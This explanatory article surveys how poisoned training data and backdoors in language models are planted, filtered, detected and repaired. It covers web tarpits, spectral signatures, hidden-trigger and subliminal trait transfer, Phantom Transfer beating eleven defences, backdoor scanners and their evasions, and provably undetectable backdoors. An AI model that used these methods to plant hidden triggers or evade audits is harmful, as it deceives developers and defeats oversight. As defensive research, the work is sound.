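Some website owners waste crawlers' time with a tarpit, an endless maze of computer-generated pages. When Zhang and colleagues crawled an ordinary test site, they ran out of links after 395 requests. On a tarpit called Iocaine, they still had 5,053 unvisited addresses after 1,500 requests.

Tarpit pages are mostly nonsense, and the text pipelines kept at most 6.7% of the pages the researchers generated with Iocaine and a second tool, Nepenthes. But formatting made a large difference. When the researchers rebuilt the page design of a blogger's home-made tarpit, FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages. It kept 16.4% when the pages lacked punctuation at the end of each paragraph.

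In Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 distinct documents from three addresses, all run by the tools' own developers. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers also looked up one independent site that served Poison Fountain's pages, but Common Crawl had no record of it. The study therefore gives no evidence that participating website owners have put any of this poison into the archive.

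The researchers also searched 443 million documents of the released FineWeb dataset and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. This roughly matches the expected number, because Common Crawl had saved 36 maze pages in the relevant months and FineWeb's pipeline keeps about 3% of such pages. FineWeb stops at June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

These measurements show that public filters respond to a document's form and miss errors in fluent text. Zhang and colleagues could not test the private filters of commercial developers. They also did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so their measurements don't show that it has damaged one.

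### Spectral signatures

A developer who can't recognise poison by its form can look at how a trained model processes it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) does this for image classifiers. Each layer of a network turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers. Suppose an attacker has put a small mark on pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". Only the mark links these pictures to the label, so training gives it a strong effect on the vectors. As a result, the vectors of the marked planes share a feature that those of real birds lack.

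The method looks for this shared component:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every example with a given label through it and record each vector from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average of these vectors from each one.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Give each example a score for how far it lies along v, in either direction.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones expected.
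7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on what remains.

The score is

score = ((vector − average) · v)²

Suppose ten pictures are labelled "bird", and each has a vector of two numbers. Eight are real birds, two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The other two are marked planes, both at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and subtracting it moves the planes to (4, 0). The variance is 4.4 in the first number and 0.4 in the second, so v points along the first. Each plane scores 16, and no bird scores more than 4. A defender who expects up to two poisoned pictures removes three, which are the two planes and one bird.

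The result changes if the birds differ more from each other. If the four birds at (0, 1) and (0, −1) move to (0, 4) and (0, −4), the variance in the second number rises to 6.4, so v now points in that direction. Those four birds each score 16 and the planes score zero, so the defender removes three birds and keeps both planes.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small pictures in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 marked pictures to one class. In most runs, filtering left ten or fewer of them. In the worst run, it left 57 of 250, but the attack's success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. The rate for a network trained only on clean data was 1.2%. Applying the same calculation to the pixels instead of the network's vectors did not work.

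The filter also removes good data. A defender who expects 250 poisoned pictures but doesn't know which class they are in removes 375 from each class. Even if that catches all the poison, it also discards 3,500 clean pictures, or 7% of the dataset.

### When poisoned examples do not stand out

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate poisoned from clean examples if

D² ≥ 6σ² / ε

D is the distance between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one, σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. D has to be about 11 times σ at a share of 5%, and about 1,900 times σ at 0.00016%, the share of poison in the largest corpus of the gibberish experiment. The method can still work when this condition fails, but a few poisoned examples add so little variance that ordinary differences will usually determine v.

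Pretraining text also has no labels. A developer could treat the whole corpus as one class, but the largest differences within it would then probably be between kinds of text, such as recipes and source code. The filter can handle some variety within a class. When the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", it still left at most six poisoned pictures. Labelled fine-tuning data suits the method better, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes its use on code models, where backdoors worked every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

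An attacker can also make the poison resemble clean data. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned pictures had no visible trigger. The researchers told a statistical filter which class contained the 100 poisoned pictures and had it flag 135 pictures in that class. In most of their tests, it flagged none of the poisoned pictures, although picking 135 at random would have found about 15.

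Activation clustering uses the same kind of vectors. As *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains, a poisoned network gives a real bird and a marked plane the same label for different reasons, so their vectors should form separate groups. The defender reduces each vector to a few numbers, then splits each class into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. But k-means produces two clusters from clean data too, so the defender must still decide whether either one is poison. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the groups also overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

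Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's error on a particular test input. This could help a developer find data that made the model worse in general. Tran and colleagues note that it does not directly help with backdoors, which cause no errors on ordinary test inputs. A developer who had already found an answer caused by a backdoor's trigger could try to trace it to the training examples responsible.

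### A trigger that appears nowhere in the data

Searching the corpus for a known trigger can fail too. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. They designed the method to let dataset owners prove that someone else had trained on their data, but acknowledge that an attacker could use it to plant harmful behaviour.

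The researchers calculated the training gradient that the secret prompt and response would produce, then searched for other strings of tokens with a similar one. They measured similarity as

similarity = cos(angle between the two gradients)

A value of 1 means training on the substitute pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the secret, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated.

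Bouaziz and colleagues then trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. The secret responses were random tokens from a vocabulary of 49,136, so an unpoisoned model would rank a given one among its 20 most likely next tokens only 0.04% of the time. The largest poisoned model ranked the secret tokens in its top 20 so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoned models' scores on ordinary benchmarks did not differ significantly from those of unpoisoned models.

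The poison in *Winter Soldier* evades a search for the trigger, but a publicly available quality classifier marked all of it as low quality because it consisted of strings of unrelated words and word fragments. Poison Fountain's code passes the filters because it looks normal. The *Winter Soldier* attack also requires the attacker to know the target model's design and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), and to train a similar model first.

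### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Subliminal learning, the effect behind the number lists that taught Qwen3-8B to answer in German, avoids both problems. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) credits the effect's discovery to Cloud and colleagues in 2025. In the usual demonstration, researchers tell one model (the teacher) that it loves owls and have it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tune another model (the student) on the lists, and it tends to name the owl as its favourite animal.

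This happens when teacher and student start from the same model. The instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and a student that learns to imitate those choices becomes more like the teacher in other ways. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, if both started from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, on average.

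The signal seems to be in a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding these tokens from the student mostly prevented the transfer. But a developer can find them only by comparing the teacher with others that have different traits, which requires some idea of what to look for.

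Removing visible patterns is less reliable. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), fixing the number values that carried a trait did not detectably weaken its transfer, although banning features of the data altogether did reduce it. Checking the meaning of the text doesn't help either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted them. The paraphrases were faithful, yet they passed on the preference about as well as paraphrases of unrelated sentences.

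*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to screen for such traits, but it yields only a direction inside the model. A person then has to push the model along that direction and judge whether this changes its behaviour or just its skill.

The need for a shared starting model limits the threat, because a supplier of poisoned data may not know which model a customer will train. When researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, almost nothing carried over.

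### Eleven defences against one attack

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed that limit. They told a teacher model to give short answers and to feel positively about a chosen target: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The model then answered questions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or in which another model detected any positive feeling towards it. The remaining answers looked short and ordinary.

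The preference still transferred to models from other companies. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, after training on answers written by Google's Gemma 3, named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader and so on. It almost never did so after training on clean answers.

| Defence applied to the training data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
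| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Judge model with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so chance alone can move it by around seven points. The judge model flagged no more than 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The same kind of judge had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the low rate was not simply due to a poor detector.

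Paraphrasing cut the average in the table from 60% to about 33%, although it failed for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of even the strongest defences as marginal, which understates this result. They suggest that models from different companies learn similar associations between subtle wording and a subject, which would explain why the preference can pass between them and survive paraphrasing.

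The test setup helps explain the poor results for spectral signatures and activation clustering. Both methods search for a poisoned minority within mostly clean data, but every example in these datasets was poisoned. The researchers also used vectors from a general-purpose text model instead of the model they had trained, although the original method relies on training to make the poison stand out.

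The attack needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so the percentage of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number. Someone who can add only a few examples to a large collection would probably achieve little. The risk is greater for a company that buys or downloads a complete dataset written by someone else's model.

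### Records of origin and checks of correctness

If a developer can't find poison by examining the text itself, they can check where the text came from. A provenance record lists each document's source, the time of collection and every later change. Zhang and colleagues used such information to trace the tarpit page in FineWeb. Its timestamp matched a Common Crawl capture to the second, which showed that both copies came from the same download. A developer with these records can delete everything from a source that turns out to be bad.

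Blocking known sources takes little work. People had disclosed all three captured addresses on Reddit, so a developer who followed those discussions could have excluded them. But recording where each page came from is less useful when an otherwise legitimate website forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain, because the poison then carries that website's address. To detect this, a developer could download a sample of pages a second time while posing as an ordinary visitor and compare the copies. This would take extra downloads and raise false alarms on pages that change often. Accepting only well-known sources would avoid some of this work but exclude much of the web.

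The alternative is to check whether documents are correct. Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying programming interfaces, the behaviour of programs and factual claims. Automatic tools can easily check syntax and library names, but Poison Fountain's code does as well as real code on both checks. Finding broken logic usually requires running the program against tests that specify the right result, and most code on the web has no such tests.

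Language models could read the documents instead, but they are not yet good at it. Six models received the same written criteria as the human auditors of Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the auditors ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the auditors' agreement with each other was 0.92.

Having a model read the whole corpus to check it would also take a lot of computation. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. A checker as large as the new model would therefore add about a third to the computation needed for training, and a checker a tenth of that size would add about 3%.

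False alarms are also a problem because poison is rare. Suppose one document in 100,000 is poisoned, and a checker catches 90% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Only about one flagged document in 1,100 would be poisoned. Discarding every flagged document would remove about 90 billion tokens of good text from a corpus the size of Olmo 3's largest pool.

Even a perfect check of correctness would not stop Phantom Transfer, because a correct answer can still carry the preference. A record of which model wrote the answers and under what instructions would be more useful, but the developer would have to trust the supplier to keep it honestly.

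## Searching a finished model for a backdoor: the ToxScreen test

A company that downloads a finished model usually gets no training data with it, so it can't filter the documents or trace their sources. It has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditor can do this with the model's weights and an idea of which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. The auditor doesn't know the trigger, has no unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison, and can't be sure that there is a backdoor.

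### About 800 backdoored models

The researchers fine-tuned roughly 800 backdoored models, starting from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most of them and 1% or 5% for the rest. The attacks aimed to make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in an extremely negative tone, or disparage one famous businessman.

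Some triggers were fixed text, such as a common short word or a phrase stating the year. Others were broader. One backdoor responded to various names for a US politician, including one that never appeared in training, and another responded to youth slang. The attack on the businessman needed no added words because any prompt about him was the trigger.

The table shows how often the strongest backdoor of each kind worked when the trigger was present. The figures in brackets are for the same models without the trigger.

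| Aim | 1 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Label harmful prompts as safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Write negatively | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
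| Disparage the businessman | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Several attacks barely worked, including the negative-tone attack on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. No search can recover a trigger that does nothing, so these cases are of little use for judging the search methods.

### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues tried three searches guided by the model's gradients, and none of them ever recovered a planted trigger. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds five tokens to a harmful request and calculates

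loss = −ln P(compliant opening | request + five tokens)

The compliant opening is a short phrase that models often use to begin a helpful answer. The program uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make that phrase more likely. It then tests a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats this up to 300 times.

Any five tokens that make the model comply will lower the loss, whether or not an attacker planted them. Ordinary models have many such weaknesses, known as jailbreaks, and a backdoored model may have only one planted trigger, so the search tends to end at a jailbreak. One variant of the search also pushed the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with refusing, but a jailbreak can do that too.

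This kind of search began with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that researchers also tried on malware detectors, looks for the smallest change to an input that produces each label. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. These searches are easier because a classifier has a limited list of labels and a program can adjust pixels gradually. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *BAIT* why language models offer neither advantage. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token answer could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, and the search has to swap whole tokens.

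Some words also produce the suspected behaviour without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally leads a model to classify a text as positive, and recommends excluding such words from the search.

### A look-up with the answer in the pool

A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added each one to about 150 prompts, and sorted the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

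However, the researchers had added the true trigger to the pool, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real auditor would know neither the trigger nor its position. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 would contain a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would include any one-token trigger. At 1,000 answers a second, this would take a little over five hours, compared with an hour for the original pool.

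Longer triggers are the main difficulty. Pairs of tokens from the same pool would give 576 million candidates (24,000²), which would take 1,000 days to test at that speed. Triggers of three tokens would take about 66,000 years. The look-up shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger once it is on the list, but most of the work in finding a trigger longer than one token is getting it onto that list.

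Even a trigger on the list can be hard to pick out. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests 97% of the time, but the median random token did so 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to mislabel harmful prompts, the trigger ranked first, but this didn't set it apart because 97% of the random tokens also reversed the label. In another model of that size, trained to answer harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

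The training data may explain why random tokens worked so well. The clean examples had no extra word where the trigger would have been, so they didn't teach the model to ignore other stray words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. When other words work too, a backdoor is easier to notice but its exact trigger is harder to identify. An attacker could keep other words from working by including near misses of the trigger among the clean examples.

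### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how each candidate changed the link between the prompt and the model's weights. They started with B, a number that shows how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusing. They then calculated

σ = largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

ρ = σ with the candidate / σ without it

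Here θ stands for the weights and x for the prompt. A high σ means a small change to the prompt can greatly alter how B depends on the weights. σ is normally high when a model refuses a request. The researchers expected a trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism and lower σ, which would make ρ small.

Most of the jailbreak-like tokens had a ρ above 0.8, while the planted triggers generally fell below it. An auditor could therefore select tokens that often cause the feared behaviour, then discard those with a high ρ. The evidence for the second step is thin because the researchers averaged the planted triggers for each model size, which hides how many individual triggers would pass. They also describe a cut-off of 0.7 in their method but report this result at 0.8.

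The backdoor triggered by a politician's names also responded to the names of other politicians. In one model, the names of two other US presidents set it off up to 97% of the time, and ρ fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor would learn the general subject of the trigger but not whose name the attacker had used. The attack on the businessman is harder to find, since an auditor who doesn't already suspect that he is the target is unlikely to discover it by looking up random tokens.

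### Warning signs that need a clean copy

Backdoored models averaged within about 2.5% of clean ones on four general benchmarks. Scores on one of these, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%, falling in models trained to answer harmful requests and rising in those trained to write negatively. Hughes and colleagues recommend treating such changes as a sign of tampering, but they measured them against models fine-tuned on the same data without poison. Their auditor doesn't have those models, and can't tell from a single score whether it has changed.

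They also regard a model as suspicious if almost any stray word can jailbreak it. This check doesn't require a clean copy of the model, but poor safety training could produce the same weakness, so the result is a reason to investigate or reject the model, not proof of a backdoor.

An attacker can try to remove such signs by training the model to match the original on prompts without the trigger. When the researchers did this, the negative-tone backdoor still worked about 68% of the time in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The backdoor for harmful requests worked only 9% of the time on average, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability.

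### Looking for the answer instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues avoid the trigger altogether. Their scanner, BAIT, relies on a side effect of training a model to give one fixed answer, such as a sentence of propaganda. Once the model has produced the first token of that answer, it tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to 20 harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues all of them in the same way. For a sequence of n tokens, it calculates

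Q = (1/n) × sum, from the second token on, of each token's average probability across the prompts

A model with a Q above 0.9 counts as backdoored. Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate, so when several next tokens look plausible, BAIT also checks what follows each one. In one case, the correct token had an estimated probability of 17% and a wrong one had 26%. But the next word of the attacker's answer had a probability of 99% after the correct token, while the most likely continuation of the wrong token had a probability of 17%.

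BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models, compared with about 0.61 for five gradient searches adapted to the same task. It needs only the probabilities of possible next tokens, not the weights, and it also flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. An attacker could get below the 0.9 threshold only by altering 40% of the training data, which cut the quality of the model's ordinary answers by a third.

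BAIT works less well when the attacker's answer isn't fixed text. It missed the backdoors described in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which respond to the length of a prompt. Computer code causes more trouble. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that BAIT wrongly flagged 70% of clean code models on average because ordinary code is repetitive. It also missed poisoned models because the same security flaw can appear with different variable and file names.

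Their own scanner, CodeScan, replaces such names with placeholders and compares the structure of the code. If the same structure keeps appearing, a language model checks it for a security flaw the auditor has named in advance. In a study of 117 models, CodeScan's average F1 score was about 0.98, and it falsely flagged 7.4% of clean models on average. It also works on poisoned models that have no trigger, but it wouldn't report a type of flaw the auditor hadn't named.

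### Making a model recite its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start with even less information than the ToxScreen auditor. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, uses only the model's files and doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It exploits the fact that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples:

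1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Add pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and score their effects on the model.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three effects of a trigger:

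score = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × uncertainty + ζ × similarity)

Attention measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. Uncertainty measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, with adjustments for empty or repetitive output. Similarity measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A real trigger tends to lower attention, uncertainty and similarity, because the model processes it largely separately from the prompt and then gives a narrow range of unusual answers.

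The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. In the three model families where both scanners finished, BAIT found 43%, 92% and 77% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for this scanner. The last step depends on the behaviour, since the researchers used one test for fixed sentences and another for insecure code.

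The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Long triggers, which defeat the look-up, are therefore less of a problem for the scanner, at least in models that respond to fragments.

The method depends on the model leaking a recognisable trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the trigger. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step.

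Earlier work had looked for backdoors in a model's internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity of the Sleeper Agents models. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the probes accurately separated harmful behaviour from normal behaviour, but an auditor needs prompts that activate the backdoor to use them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that, with a known trigger, internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models that switched to French or German. A probe may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model in use, when someone might supply the trigger, than for inspecting it beforehand.

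### Poison tied to a task

Some poisoned models have no trigger to recover. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever a user asks for a certain kind of task, such as writing a short verse. They ran the Microsoft scanner on 18 of these models and it flagged none, although its output contained fragments of the planted content every time. It flagged only two of four models with ordinary triggers.

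The ToxScreen test requires the original model from before fine-tuning and a list of tasks the attacker might have chosen. It gives the original and fine-tuned models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which the models' next-token probabilities differ most. It then samples answers to those tasks and looks for words or phrases that the original model never uses. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the test reports poisoning.

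The method named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. Many of the misses involved weak attacks. Among the 53 Llama models that inserted the content in at least 60% of their answers, it named the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, apparently because that model had picked up the phrase "make sure" from its harmless training data. Checking all 141 tasks instead of three would have flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

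The method's main weakness is its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method declared 100 of the 108 Llama models clean. An attacker also avoided detection by rotating five names for the same thing, so that no single name appeared often enough. Training on 40 or 100 harmless tasks instead of 20 reduced the number of models in which the method identified the poisoned task from 8 of 12 to at most 2, although a longer shortlist restored the result. Access to the models' internal activity helped only if the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models.

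### What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

All these scanners look for traces that known attacks leave behind. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors without leaving any trace that a practical test could find. Their attacker trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

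|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A negligible difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that size. Someone with unlimited computing time might still find the backdoor.

The weaker version of the result, black-box undetectability, covers an auditor who can only send inputs to the classifier and read its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve it for any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier changes its answer when the input carries a valid signature. If nobody can forge signatures, nobody without the key can find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ.

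White-box undetectability also holds against an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The researchers proved it only for particular kinds of model. One is a classifier built on randomly chosen features, using a method called random Fourier features. The attacker runs the normal training program on the normal data but picks the random numbers to contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar proof for a network with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem.

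In these constructions, the attacker either alters the classifier or chooses the random numbers used in training. A person who only posts text on the web or submits files to a malware service can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues say an attacker could in principle use data poisoning, but think spectral signatures would probably make it detectable. They did not prove this, and spectral signatures did poorly against Phantom Transfer. The proofs also concern classifiers, not large language models. They matter most to a company that pays someone else to train its model or downloads one from a stranger, because even a perfect scan by today's methods could not guarantee that such a model is clean.

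### Repairing a poisoned model

An auditor who has found a trigger can fine-tune the model to answer normally when it appears, but should then test similar words, since those may also set off the backdoor. If the auditor knows only the behaviour, they can train the model against it, as with Pythia's switch to German. General safety training is less reliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made the Sleeper Agents backdoors harder to detect.

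A repair can also look complete when it isn't, as Tian and Rizoiu found with capital cities, so an auditor should test the model on more than the question that revealed the problem.

Unlearning methods try to remove an unwanted behaviour without retraining the model from scratch. One such method, pruning, deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer connections than general knowledge does. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on their backdoored models. Deleting half of the attention heads, which pass information between tokens, cut the average success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from about 21% to 10%. Deleting half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. In both cases, the models kept only about three quarters of their score on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

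Pruning worked less well on the negative-tone backdoor. Removing half of the same parts reduced its success rate from 46% to about 26%, but also reduced general knowledge by about a quarter. When the researchers removed 90%, the models did no better than guessing on MMLU, yet the backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%.

Deleting parts of a model more precisely requires knowing which ones control the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, removing certain internal features stopped models from switching languages, but the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. Fine-tuning therefore can't guarantee a repair when the attacker controlled the original training.

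Retraining the model from scratch on clean data avoids leftover poison, but it is expensive, and the developer must first find the poisoned documents or discard every source that might contain them. A company that hires someone else to retrain the model also has to trust that trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed program with properly random numbers, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.
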